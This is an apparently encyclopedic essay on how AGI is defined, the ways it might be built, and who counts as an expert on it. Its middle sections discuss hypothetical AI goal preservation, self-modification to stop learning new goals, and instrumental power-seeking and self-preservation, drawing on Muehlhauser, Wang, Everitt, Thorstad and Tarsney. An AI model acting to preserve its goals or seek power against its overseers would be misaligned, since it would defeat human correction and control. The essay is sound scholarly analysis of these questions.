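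Aguilera Briones finds only a partial fit and does not decide whether the rival sides accept a shared example. AGI clearly has several parts that people rank differently. For example, they disagree about whether strength in mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. Common definitions of AGI have also changed, dropping physical tasks when robots lagged behind.

Whether AGI is a *valued* achievement is less clear. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that people cannot agree on what intelligence is because their values conflict, and that deciding which kinds are worth building is a political question. People who expect AGI to be a catastrophe still use the term to credit a machine with something impressive, even though they would not welcome it.

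The fifth condition is that people know others dispute their definitions. Many people who talk about AGI don't meet it, because they assume that everyone means the same thing. This is ordinary confusion, and asking them what they mean should help. Specialists fit the condition better, because they know about these disputes.

AGI fits the sixth condition worst. Supporters of rival ideas of democracy can look back to the French Revolution, but no machine has that status in arguments about AGI. The human mind is the obvious substitute, though Yann LeCun denies that human intelligence is general. The lack of an accepted example also makes the seventh condition hard to apply, although competition between definitions has produced better tests.

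So AGI only partly meets Gallie's conditions. Suppose everyone agreed to call OpenAI's target "worker AI" and François Chollet's "learner AI". Separate names would end all confusion about the two kinds of bank, but they would end only part of the dispute about AGI. People would stop talking past one another and could forecast and measure each target separately, yet they would still argue about which one deserved the funding and the alarm. More test results could inform that argument but not settle it, because it is partly about what people value.

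### Borderline cases

A concept with no sharp boundary, such as baldness, still has meaning, and people who need an exact boundary can add a rule. British drivers, for instance, must use headlights on unlit roads from half an hour after sunset. The rule sets a point in the dusk that works for road safety, without settling when night begins. An astronomer would choose a later point.

AGI is harder to handle this way because machine abilities, unlike darkness, do not increase along a single scale. One system might reason brilliantly but remember nothing from the day before, while another remembers well but reasons poorly. People who disagree about which is nearer to AGI are weighing those abilities differently. But a rule can still work if it specifies the abilities and the purpose.

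Aguilera Briones scores definitions of AGI only for their use in deciding publicly whether a system qualifies. The five criteria are whether competent judges would agree on a test's result (testability) and whether the definition requires breadth, specifies how far the system must act on its own, fixes the standard of comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time. The definition in OpenAI's charter gets a middle score on all five. The popular idea of AGI as a machine that beats humans at cognitive tasks gets a middle score for testability and low scores for the rest. These scores are one person's judgments, and nobody else had yet checked whether they would score the definitions the same way.

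The scores would change with the purpose, as Aguilera Briones acknowledges. Researchers who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate a lot of vagueness. A regulator who wants early warning of danger can accept a definition that sometimes causes false alarms, but a company that loses contractual rights because of a false alarm will probably sue.

### The case against AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argue that researchers need precision to steer a field. They describe six traps that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse.

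Vagueness leads directly to the "illusion of consensus", because a shared word hides disagreement about the goal. It also leads directly to "supercharging bad science", because a researcher who never states an exact hypothesis can present almost any result as support for it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a claim that a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context was evidence of "imagination". Without a definition of imagination, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the claim.

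Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call another trap "generality debt", after technical debt, the shortcuts in software that somebody has to fix later. Developers rely on a system being "general" to put off deciding what it is for. An engineer can test a lift with the loads it will carry, but a system advertised for everything has no normal conditions to test it under. They count eight meanings of generality in machine learning, such as handling many tasks and handling data unlike the training data, and note that most papers do not specify which one they use.

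Even a perfect definition of AGI would leave three other traps in place. The first is "presuming value-neutrality", or treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on values. "Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" argues that Legg and Hutter did this with universal intelligence. The second is the "goal lottery", in which money or luck decides which goals researchers adopt. Luck has shaped the field before. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models, revived in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to suit it. The third is "normalized exclusion", which keeps out experts in other fields, people whom the technology affects, and universities that cannot afford the computing power.

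The reported $100 billion threshold is far more exact than the charter, yet it is a good example of a goal chosen for financial reasons. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore object largely to having one dominant goal, rather than to its vagueness. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals, spread resources more evenly among them, and involve more people in choosing them.

They also consider the objection that better definitions could avoid the traps. They grant that *Levels of AGI* already makes some of the disagreements explicit, and they cannot rule out that later definitions will do better. But they respond that people often like AGI as a goal precisely because it unites the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think the word has acquired so much cultural meaning that no definition could separate it from the hype.

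Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" as a common aim, if the field does need one. That is even vaguer than AGI, and people have argued for thousands of years about what benefits them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that everyone knows this, so nobody mistakes the phrase for an engineering specification. They accept that contested concepts can be useful, and cite an argument that disagreement about privacy helps the idea adapt to new technology. But if a vague term is acceptable when everyone knows it is vague, the trouble with AGI is that it sounds more precise than it is, and people who use the term could fix that by stating what they mean.

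### Who benefits from vagueness?

Hanna and Bender (2025) suspect that some people prefer not to say what they mean by AGI. In *The Myth of AGI*, they call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and think it helps technology executives collect billions while avoiding accountability. They point to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who argued that people should not worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. This claim is harder to disprove when AGI is only vaguely defined.

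*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such a promise can survive failure. A company that promises AGI can change the date, the product or the meaning of the word, and this keeps investors interested because nobody can yet check whether the company has kept its promise. By contrast, a company will find it hard to recover if it promises a new kind of insulin that does not work, because everyone knows what insulin is supposed to do.

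Vagueness could plausibly attract money this way, but the evidence comes from statements and documents by people promoting AGI, and it does not show that investors would have paid less for a clearer promise. The investors with the most at stake did not rely on the word alone. Microsoft reportedly got a profit threshold, then a panel, then a date. Amazon's contract had a milestone precise enough to define in a filing, though the public cannot read the definition. Vagueness probably misleads voters and small investors more than it misleads companies that can afford to write their own definitions.

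Hanna and Bender suggest that listeners ask what problem a speaker is using AGI to cover up. That question is useful for examining the speaker's motives, but an executive can profit from a forecast that turns out to be right. Finding out whether a system can do a job requires testing it.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) that debates over the definition miss a more basic problem. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss an explosion and the bomb changed the world quickly. They expect that no particular level of AI ability will stand out, and that reaching one will have no immediate effect.

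Narayanan and Kapoor divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and reject each. Whether a system meets a definition based on economic impact depends on the world as much as on the system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, so laboratory tests can't settle the question. Definitions based on what happens inside a system, such as whether it truly understands, are hard to test, and the two care about effects anyway. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that do well on the benchmarks without being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to recognize a system as AGI only in retrospect.

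Narayanan and Kapoor also separate *capability*, which is what a system can do, from *power*, which is what people allow it to do. Writing difficult software is a capability, while access to a company's bank account is power, which the company can refuse however well the system writes software. They therefore reject the idea that humans must lose control once AI reaches some level of capability. They expect businesses to keep supervising AI because mistakes are expensive, and want regulation to reinforce this. The distinction is sound, but it does not prove that businesses will behave this way, because the more capable a system is, the more a company gives up by restricting its access.

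Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow effects relies on electricity, computing and the internet, which all took decades to spread through the economy. AI has spread faster in one sense. ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users in July 2026, less than four years after its launch, according to PYMNTS. But Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that asking a chatbot for a recipe is very different from reorganising a hospital around AI.

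They go too far in claiming that no declaration of AGI could have practical consequences. Five months after their essay, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an agreement under which a verified declaration would have stopped payments. People can make almost any threshold matter by attaching consequences to it, as schools do with exam grades.

A change can also be enormous without a clear starting point. Historians cannot name the day the Industrial Revolution began, but a weaver in 1800 would still have been wise to prepare for it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny this, and they want governments to plan for decades of gradual change. They also want governments to watch for AI that can rapidly improve itself, which they think could cause sudden effects. They object to using AGI as the warning sign, because it might arrive long before such self-improvement or long after it.

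### When the edges start to matter

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends the vague term by comparing progress in AI with driving towards a region whose edges matter only on arrival. A family driving from London to the Lake District needs to know that it is several hours away in the north-west and that they should pack for rain, but not exactly where it begins. Similarly, a government could decide to train more AI specialists without knowing exactly which system will count as the first AGI.

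Toner has a similar view of AGI, which she calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, but she thinks AI has already reached the cloud. When the term came into use in the early 2000s, AI systems sorted post by zip code or detected credit card fraud. They were far outside the cloud, so "AGI" was a useful name for something much more capable and general. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. One person may now use "AGI" to mean a chatbot with good tools, and another to mean AI that could run civilisation without humans.

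Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways. That may be too early for some uses, since people in 2022 could still say "AGI" to mean something plainly beyond ChatGPT, and most listeners would have understood. The term became much less useful once serious people began announcing that AGI had arrived, which Toner dates to April 2025.

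Even in borderline cases, some people need more precision than others. Walkers can cross the boundary of the Lake District National Park without noticing, but someone who wants to build a house needs to know whether the plot is inside the park, because the planning rules differ. Similarly, a company that ties a payment to AGI needs to know whether a given system counts.

### Would other terms be sharper?

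Toner recommends that people name what they have in mind instead of saying "AGI". They often use the term to predict that things will become very different after some point, and Toner wants them to specify what will cause the change. The table lists Toner's suggested candidates, along with three other common terms.

| Term | Meaning | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution | How to recognise it before the change has happened |
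| Powerful AI | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's term for AI that can, for example, prove unsolved theorems and direct experiments | How much depends on its abilities, and how much on what people allow it to do |
| Fully automated AI research | AI that develops better AI without human researchers | Whether people may still choose the goals and pay for the computers |
| AI as adaptable as humans | AI that can take up new kinds of work as people do | How to allow for what each has already learned |
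| Self-sufficient AI | AI that no longer needs humans for energy, chips or anything else | How to test this without letting it try |
| Conscious AI | AI that has experiences | What evidence would settle it |
| Superintelligence | AI far smarter than humans in most or all ways | How much smarter, and in which ways |

One advantage of the term "transformative AI" is that it does not require a machine to resemble a person. A collection of narrow systems could qualify if together they changed the world enough. But the term has the weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor find in every definition based on impact. The same system might transform one country and hardly affect another that banned it, and nobody could tell on the day of its release whether it was transformative. Historians also disagree about how fast the Industrial Revolution changed things, so comparing AI to it is inexact too. The term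 is more useful for discussing what to prepare for than for deciding whether transformative AI has arrived.

"Fully automated AI research" is more precise than "AGI" because it refers to one kind of work, which a few companies do and can observe. A company could remove its researchers from a project for six months and compare its progress with that of a similar project that kept them. People could still disagree about "fully" if, for example, AI ran every experiment but a committee of people decided which projects got the chips. A forecaster could settle this by adding a sentence to the definition, but that would not work for AGI, because people disagree about what kind of thing to measure. The wording matters for forecasts because experts give very different dates when surveys describe similar milestones differently.

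Narrower terms are more precise than "AGI" because they cover less. AI that automated its own research could start a rapid acceleration in AI progress while being useless as a nurse, so someone worried about jobs would need to watch a different milestone. Replacing "AGI" therefore means making several forecasts instead of one. This helps people who have to act on the forecasts, because a nursing college and a government department that monitors AI laboratories should prepare for different events.

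People also use "AGI" to say that AI still has a long way to go. Toner suggests using "superintelligence" for this instead. She admits that the term is also vague, but says it is still far enough beyond today's systems to indicate a clear direction. She also likes vivid milestones that are hard to misread, such as humanity's energy output growing tenfold every year. A reader of her essay replied that misleading definitions of "superintelligence" had already begun to appear. "Fully automated AI research" could also acquire misleading definitions if a large payment came to depend on it.

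## Does what we can know about AGI depend on how it is built?

Most definitions of AGI describe what a system can do but not how to build it. The word "aircraft" similarly covers balloons, gliders and helicopters. Someone in 1850 who expected better aircraft could have known that these aircraft would need something to hold up their weight, but not whether they would need runways. There are at least six development paths to AGI, and some claims true of a machine built one way would be false of one built another way.

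### Six development paths

The leading laboratories mostly work by scaling up language models. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did when it earned a high score. The scores come from people rating its answers or a computer checking its code and proofs. Greg Brockman of OpenAI is betting on a single model that handles speech, images and text with small adjustments. R&D World reports his argument that better initial training makes every later stage easier, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes when it practises. The goals of such an AGI would emerge from training without anyone having written them down.

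Yann LeCun thinks this path will fall short, partly because the physical world is much harder to predict than text. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with Google's James Manyika (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that a model can give a probability for every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. The earlier frames don't determine most of the detail, such as how each leaf will flutter. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) converts each frame into an abstract summary that leaves out the unpredictable parts, then predicts the next summary. Its designers have to prevent "collapse", in which the system produces the same summary for every frame and so predicts perfectly without learning anything. LeCun wants to use such predictions in a *world model*, which works out what would happen after each possible action.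 Someone would give an AGI of this kind an explicit goal, and it would plan by searching for actions that achieve it. LeCun thinks building one will take a few conceptual breakthroughs.

Gary Marcus favours hybrids of neural networks and symbolic reasoning, which applies logical rules to explicit statements. He argues that the mind has parts that work in different ways, while language models do everything by predicting sequences. A hybrid might use a network to turn a contract into formal statements and a separate program to work out what follows from them. The program's conclusions are certain if its premises are true, so engineers could guarantee some of what a hybrid does, but not that the network had translated the contract correctly.

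Cognitive architectures start from a theory of how a whole mind works. Pei Wang's NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) treats every belief as open to revision and derives new goals from its beliefs, so its goals can conflict and change. Ben Goertzel and others have built systems with a "global workspace", according to Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*. The idea comes from the theory that the brain handles routine tasks automatically but needs awareness for new tasks that no single part of the brain can manage. Wang expects an AGI to follow roughly the same principles as a human mind but not to behave like a person, because its body and experience would be different.

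Engineers could emulate a particular person's brain without understanding how it thinks, by scanning it in enough detail to simulate it cell by cell on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson has written a book exploring the idea. A successful emulation would begin with its donor's memories and temperament, so psychologists, and especially the donor's family, would already know a good deal about it.

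AGI may also come from many specialised systems working together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call this a "patchwork AGI" in *Distributional AGI Safety*. In their example, one AI agent takes on a financial report and divides up the work. A second agent finds the company's filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse them. None of the four could produce the report alone. A network like this could become general gradually, with no clear moment of arrival, and people might still do some of its small jobs.

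Tomašev and colleagues expect specialized AI systems to remain in use because most tasks do not justify the price of the best model. Brockman, by contrast, worries that separate lines of models are hard to sustain when computing power is scarce, which is one reason OpenAI pulled back from its video generator, Sora. Both could be right, because the specialized systems might be copies of one model with different tools.

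### Will scaling be enough?

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report by 24 researchers along with a survey of its community. The survey received 475 responses, 67% from academics and 19% from researchers at companies (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of the respondents were students. When asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

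TechSpot reported this as though 76% of all 475 respondents had agreed, but respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered questions on reasoning, 31% on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% on public perceptions of AI, according to AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The 76% is therefore almost certainly a share of the people who chose the AGI questions, and they may not be typical of the other respondents.

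The survey result also depends on what "current approaches" means. In *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), AI Impacts took a similar phrase to mean known techniques with no "qualitatively new ideas", and admitted that this was imprecise. A month after the AAAI report, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which assumed that the current paradigm would continue. DeepMind's "current paradigm" included better algorithms, tools and the software around a model, as well as more computing power and data. Someone who thought AGI needed a new kind of memory could therefore answer "unlikely" to the AAAI survey and still accept DeepMind's assumption.

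The headline of Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* therefore goes too far, because a method can be insufficient without being wrong. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, drew a milder conclusion in IBM's *Beyond big models*, where she recommended integrating different approaches as well as making models bigger. Many of the study's respondents wanted substantial integration. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, though it is hard to say how that share would be measured.

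Language models have since made far more progress than the survey would have led most people to expect. According to The Decoder, the weaknesses that the AAAI report identified included poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning, and no structured memory for events. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on games that nobody had explained to it. In an October 2025 talk, Marcus had cited the disappointing launch of GPT-5 as evidence that scaling was reaching its limits, but later models have far surpassed GPT-5.

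These results are strong evidence that progress is not about to stall, but they do not show that scaling alone is enough. Astra did much better on the games when OpenAI's software preserved its earlier reasoning, so its gains came from design as well as size. The models that Artificial Analysis tested still could not do the laundry. The survey question remains open partly because nobody specified in advance which improvements would count as scaling.

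### Wang against Muehlhauser

If experts disagree about how AGI will be built, it matters how much of what they know would still hold if it were built another way. The researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Pei Wang argued about this in April 2012, before language models were a serious candidate for AGI, in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), wanted the world to speed up research on AI safety and slow down research on AI capabilities. Wang replied that this advice relied on a speculative idea of what AGI would be.

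Wang's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An AGI must adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.
2. The goals of an adaptive system change with its experience, so its designer cannot fix them at the start.
3. Making an AGI behave well is therefore mainly a matter of educating it, which requires an understanding of how it learns.
4. Nobody will understand how an AGI learns before knowing how to build one.
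5. So nobody can work out how to make an AGI safe before knowing how to build one.

Wang added that most of Muehlhauser's conclusions were about agents like AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent with unlimited computation. AIXI and NARS have little in common beyond their ambition, and Wang thought that a notion of AGI broad enough to cover both would support only trivial conclusions.

Muehlhauser preferred the broad notion, and argued that it supports at least one important conclusion:

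1. An AGI is at least as good as humans at using resources to achieve its goals, in virtually every domain.
2. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals, the ones it has for their own sake, if it still has them later.
3. A system that is so good at achieving its goals will recognise this and act on it.
4. So a very broad range of AGIs will try to keep their final goals, whatever their design.

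This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Muehlhauser took the argument from a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Wang could not access the paper, but guessed that Bostrom had made additional assumptions.

Muehlhauser accepts that experience will change AGI's *instrumental* goals, the ones it adopts as means to something else, and Wang accepts that designers can give a system any initial goals they like. They disagree about whether some goals stay fixed as the system learns. Muehlhauser thinks a capable system will protect its final goals, while Wang thinks goals it acquires later can come to dominate its initial ones.

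### Would an AGI keep its goals?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues, including Hutter, examined this step mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They imagined an agent that earns reward for winning at chess. It discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its own goal by typing a command, so that every situation counts as a complete success. Whether it types the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

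| Type of agent | Whose goals does it use to judge the future? | Does it foresee how the change would affect its actions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have at the time | It makes no difference | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | Its current ones | No | Is indifferent, so may rewrite its goal by accident |
| Realistic | Its current ones | Yes | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it will then be perfectly satisfied forever. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing chess as before, so it has no reason to type the command or to avoid it. Only the realistic agent sees that its future self would stop trying to win, which would be bad by its present standards.

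All three agents can compute without limit, and each chooses the best action by its own method of evaluation, but only one reliably keeps its goals. Muehlhauser's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from intelligence alone. As Wang suspected, it needs additional assumptions, namely that the agent foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goals.

But the same mathematics creates a problem for Wang. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent whose goals change as it learns will have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning new goals. If an adaptive system could foresee how learning would change its goals, it might have a reason to stop that learning. Wang gives no reason why this could not happen.

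People are the best-known adaptive systems, and they respond to such changes in different ways. Most twenty-year-olds know that their ambitions will shift and do nothing to prevent it, while some people take vows to bind their future selves. Muehlhauser could reply that the twenty-year-old's *final* goal, perhaps happiness, stays the same, but one can always find a constant goal that fits a system's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues note that any behaviour is ideal under a goal that gives the highest score for behaving in exactly that way. NARS would then have the constant goal of acting like NARS, even as its ordinary goals changed completely. If "having goals" covers this, Muehlhauser's conclusion is true of everything and predicts nothing, which was Wang's complaint about broad notions.

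Goal preservation therefore holds for fewer designs than Muehlhauser believed, but more than Wang allowed. LeCun's planner would nearly qualify because it would have an explicit goal and a model of consequences, though the model would also have to include the planner itself. A brain emulation would presumably be as inconsistent about its goals as the person it was copied from. A patchwork of specialists may have no single goal to preserve. Language models are the hardest to judge, because no one has written down their final goals and it is unclear whether they have any.

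Even a system that meets the conditions may not do everything that would help it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim that power would help many agents from the claim that they would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. AAAI's report blurs this distinction when it calls self-preservation and acquiring resources "logical necessities" for pursuing almost any objective.

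Thorstad's opponents fear that a machine told to cure cancer quickly would give everyone tumours to speed up its experiments. He put this plan to GPT-4o, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. The answer also depends on how the system was built, because GPT-4o had learned about human morality from a vast amount of human writing. A planner built around a single explicit goal might lack that knowledge or ignore it.

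Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts how much it predicts. We often cannot say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its final goals. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. That condition concerns an agent's situation, so it could apply to machines from any of the six paths. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which probes a language model for such tendencies, also treats instrumental convergence as a claim that depends on certain conditions.

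### Can safety come before design?

Muehlhauser also replied to Wang that much safety work does not require knowing how to build an AGI. For example, people can't tell a machine to do what humans want until they know what that is, and philosophers can work on that question without a machine. Wang partly agreed, since he doubted that people would ever agree on what goals to give a machine.

Later practice has partly supported Wang. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that effective planning would be infeasible without a basic model of how AI will be developed, and that many of DeepMind's plans would no longer be appropriate if the paradigm changed. Developers also shape language models through something like the education Wang predicted. According to AAAI, one method tells a model to prefer answers that sound like a wise and ethical person such as Gandhi, an idea most AI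 researchers would have laughed at five years earlier.

But DeepMind wrote its plan without a finished AGI. Knowing the likely path was enough to begin, which is less than Wang required. His comparison with children also understates developers' control. A reader of the dialogue pointed out that developers could monitor an AGI's thoughts, copy the versions that turned out well, and raise it in a virtual world. Another reader objected that if nobody can make AGI safe in advance, this hardly shows that people should build it.

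What we know about a path to AGI can also go out of date. DeepMind's plan did not directly address "goal drift", the risk that a model would learn so much while reasoning that its concepts, and with them its goals, would change. Wang expected something close to this in every adaptive system. DeepMind left it out partly because models were still poor at learning new things on the spot, the skill that François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles test. That reason is much weaker now that models have come close to full marks on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. DeepMind had asked researchers to watch for this kind of progress.

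### Which claims carry over?

Some claims about AGI hold however it is built, because they follow from mathematics, physics or facts about people. For example, a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 30 cities has about 4 × 10³⁰ routes to choose from. A machine that checked a billion routes a second would need more than 100 trillion years to try them all, whether it was a language model or an emulated brain. Such claims are safe, but it is easy to infer too much from them. Existing programs find the shortest route through far more than 30 cities, because they rule out huge numbers of routes without checking each one. Wang made a more useful claim of this kind, that any system with limited knowledge can do damage in a new situation simply through ignorance. This applies to every machine anyone could build, which counts against his view that a broad notion of AGI supports only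 trivial conclusions.

Other claims hold for a class of designs. Goal preservation, for example, requires an agent that foresees changes to itself and judges them by its current goals. Similarly, a developer can block dangerous uses by putting safeguards on a model only if the dangerous ability is inside a model the developer controls. DeepMind acknowledges that the safeguards would fail if the ability came from several easily copied parts working together, because a criminal could rebuild the protected part without them. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar criticism of most current safety methods, which assume a single powerful system. Anyone applying such a claim to a machine has to check whether the machine meets the condition, but does not need to know everything else about how it works.

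The most detailed claims usually hold for only one design. Collapse is a serious problem for engineers who train a JEPA, but it would not concern someone simulating a brain. GPT-4's trouble with missing letters came from the way it divided up text, and a system that read individual letters would not share it. Engineers at the leading laboratories know thousands of facts like these about language models. Many of those facts may still apply if AGI turns out to be a very large language model, but hardly any will if it turns out to be a brain emulation.

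## What would make someone an expert on a machine nobody has built?

If AGI is defined loosely enough to include the latest models, the people who study those models are AGI experts in the ordinary sense. Under a stricter definition that no machine yet meets, it is less clear what an AGI expert knows. The answer depends on what expertise is, and philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have given different accounts of it.

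### Having more true beliefs

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) says that an expert has more true beliefs about a subject, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Someone can be slightly less wrong than everyone else and still know very little, so Goldman also requires a substantial body of true beliefs and the ability to use them to answer new questions, as a doctor does with a new patient.

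Goldman separates a subject's *primary* questions, the ones people mainly want answered, from its *secondary* questions, which concern the existing evidence and how leading researchers interpret it. "Will language models lead to AGI?" is a primary question, while "How do researchers interpret the ARC-AGI-3 scores?" is a secondary one. An expert in the strong sense knows many true answers to both kinds of question. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which knowing the answers to the secondary questions is enough.

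Plenty of people are experts on AGI in the weak sense. There may also be experts in the strong sense, who already have largely correct views about how AGI will arrive and good reasons for them, but nobody can yet tell who they are. Yann LeCun and the scientists he argues with all know the evidence well, yet they cannot all be right about where language models lead.

*Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a later approach, from Goldman and Quast in 2018, that defines experts by their capacity to help laypeople understand a subject. By this definition, someone could be an expert on AGI without knowing when it will arrive. For example, they could help a minister who has two conflicting forecasts by explaining that the forecasts were based on different definitions of AGI.

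### Being able to do the work

Governments often have to make decisions before scientists agree, so they need a way to identify experts before anyone knows who is right. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002), therefore bases expertise on experience instead of truth. Collins and Evans started from the case of a sociologist who studies physicists. The sociologist begins with no expertise but may gain *interactional expertise*, which is enough to discuss the work intelligently with the physicists. *Contributory expertise* is enough to advance the work itself.

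People may be able to contribute to a science before it reaches its goal. Collins and Evans, for example, counted certain physicists as experts on detecting gravitational waves (ripples in space and time) 13 years before anyone detected one. Those physicists agreed on what they were looking for, because Einstein's theory described it. AGI researchers have no such agreement. Someone who improves language models is a contributory expert on language models, but is contributing to AGI only if language models lead to it.

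Collins and Evans call the scientists who do experiments or theory directly relevant to a dispute its *core-set*, which may have only a dozen members. They think that other scientists, however well qualified, have no more authority on the dispute than the general public. If they are right, the AAAI survey on whether scaling would produce AGI was closer to a poll of interested citizens than to expert opinion. Their view seems too harsh, since a robotics researcher can follow a paper on language models far more easily than a baker can. But it does give us a good reason not to treat "AI researcher" as a single qualification. Collins and Evans also report that scientists just outside the core-set tend to be more certain than those inside it, because they hear only simplified accounts.

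People can also have contributory expertise without formal qualifications. Fallout from the Chernobyl accident contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, which mattered for limiting the damage, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. If AGI means doing most economically valuable work, nurses and electricians may be in a similar position, because they know which parts of their work job descriptions leave out.

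The head of a large laboratory can't do all the work that goes on there. Collins and Evans say that good managers of scientific projects have *referred expertise*, which comes from having done research in a related field. Demis Hassabis has this kind of expertise because he did research in neuroscience before he founded DeepMind, whereas an executive who had only raised money would lack it.

### Learning from feedback

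In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein compared their views on when to trust an expert's intuition, and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. Klein admired skilled professionals, such as nurses who could tell that newborns were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman was more sceptical. As a young man in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

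In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable cues and plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence in a hunch is a poor guide to its accuracy, because people cannot tell by introspection whether the hunch comes from skill.

An engineer who trains language models can meet both conditions, because when she changes the training method, tests soon show whether the change helped. After hundreds of attempts, her hunch about the next one is useful. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI, and she will get feedback on her guess about the year it will arrive only once, when it arrives. Kahneman and Klein say that long-term forecasts of political events have close to no validity, and the arrival of AGI depends partly on politics, since governments can restrict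 chips or pay for data centres.

Kahneman and Klein call this mixture of skill and lack of skill "fractionated expertise", and think it is normal. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting rain than hail. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed, but not whether its shares are underpriced. Neither professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends.

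People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. A company leader who predicts that AGI will come soon may similarly attract the money and engineers that bring it about, so a correct prediction would be weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. Forecasting AGI fits the term "reflexive historical science," which Collins and Evans use for subjects like global warming, where the outcome depends partly on what people decide to do.

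These limits apply to intuition, and a formula can sometimes do better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas beat human judgment in about half and lost in only eight. Much of the formulas' advantage came from treating the same evidence the same way every time. But building a reliable formula requires many similar past cases and fairly stable conditions. Forecasters have past cases for the cost of computing power, but not for the arrival of AGI.

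### Four subjects under one name

"Expertise in AGI" covers at least four subjects, and the people who know most about one may know little about the others.

| Subject | Who might be an expert | How they find out they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How present systems work | Engineers and researchers who train and test models | An experiment fails, often within days |
| The theory of intelligent agents | Mathematicians, computer scientists and some philosophers | Someone finds a mistake in a proof, or a real system that breaks its assumptions |
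| Forecasting | Statisticians, economists and practised forecasters | The date passes, after months or decades |
| Social consequences | Economists, historians, lawyers and people who do the affected jobs | Society changes in a way they did not expect, often for several reasons at once |

Marcus Hutter's theorems about AIXI don't help predict how many chips a company will buy. Someone who can trace how a model stores a fact may not know how long hospitals take to adopt new equipment. Yet a forecast of how many nurses a country will need in 2040 depends on chip purchases, the inner workings of models, and hospitals' adoption of equipment, though perhaps not on the theory of agents.

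Nobody has to master them all. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can combine their knowledge as long as one of them learns to talk competently about the other's work, and that this group is then responsible for combining it properly. An economist who learns enough about language models to question engineers can use their answers to forecast wages, even if the engineers learn no economics.

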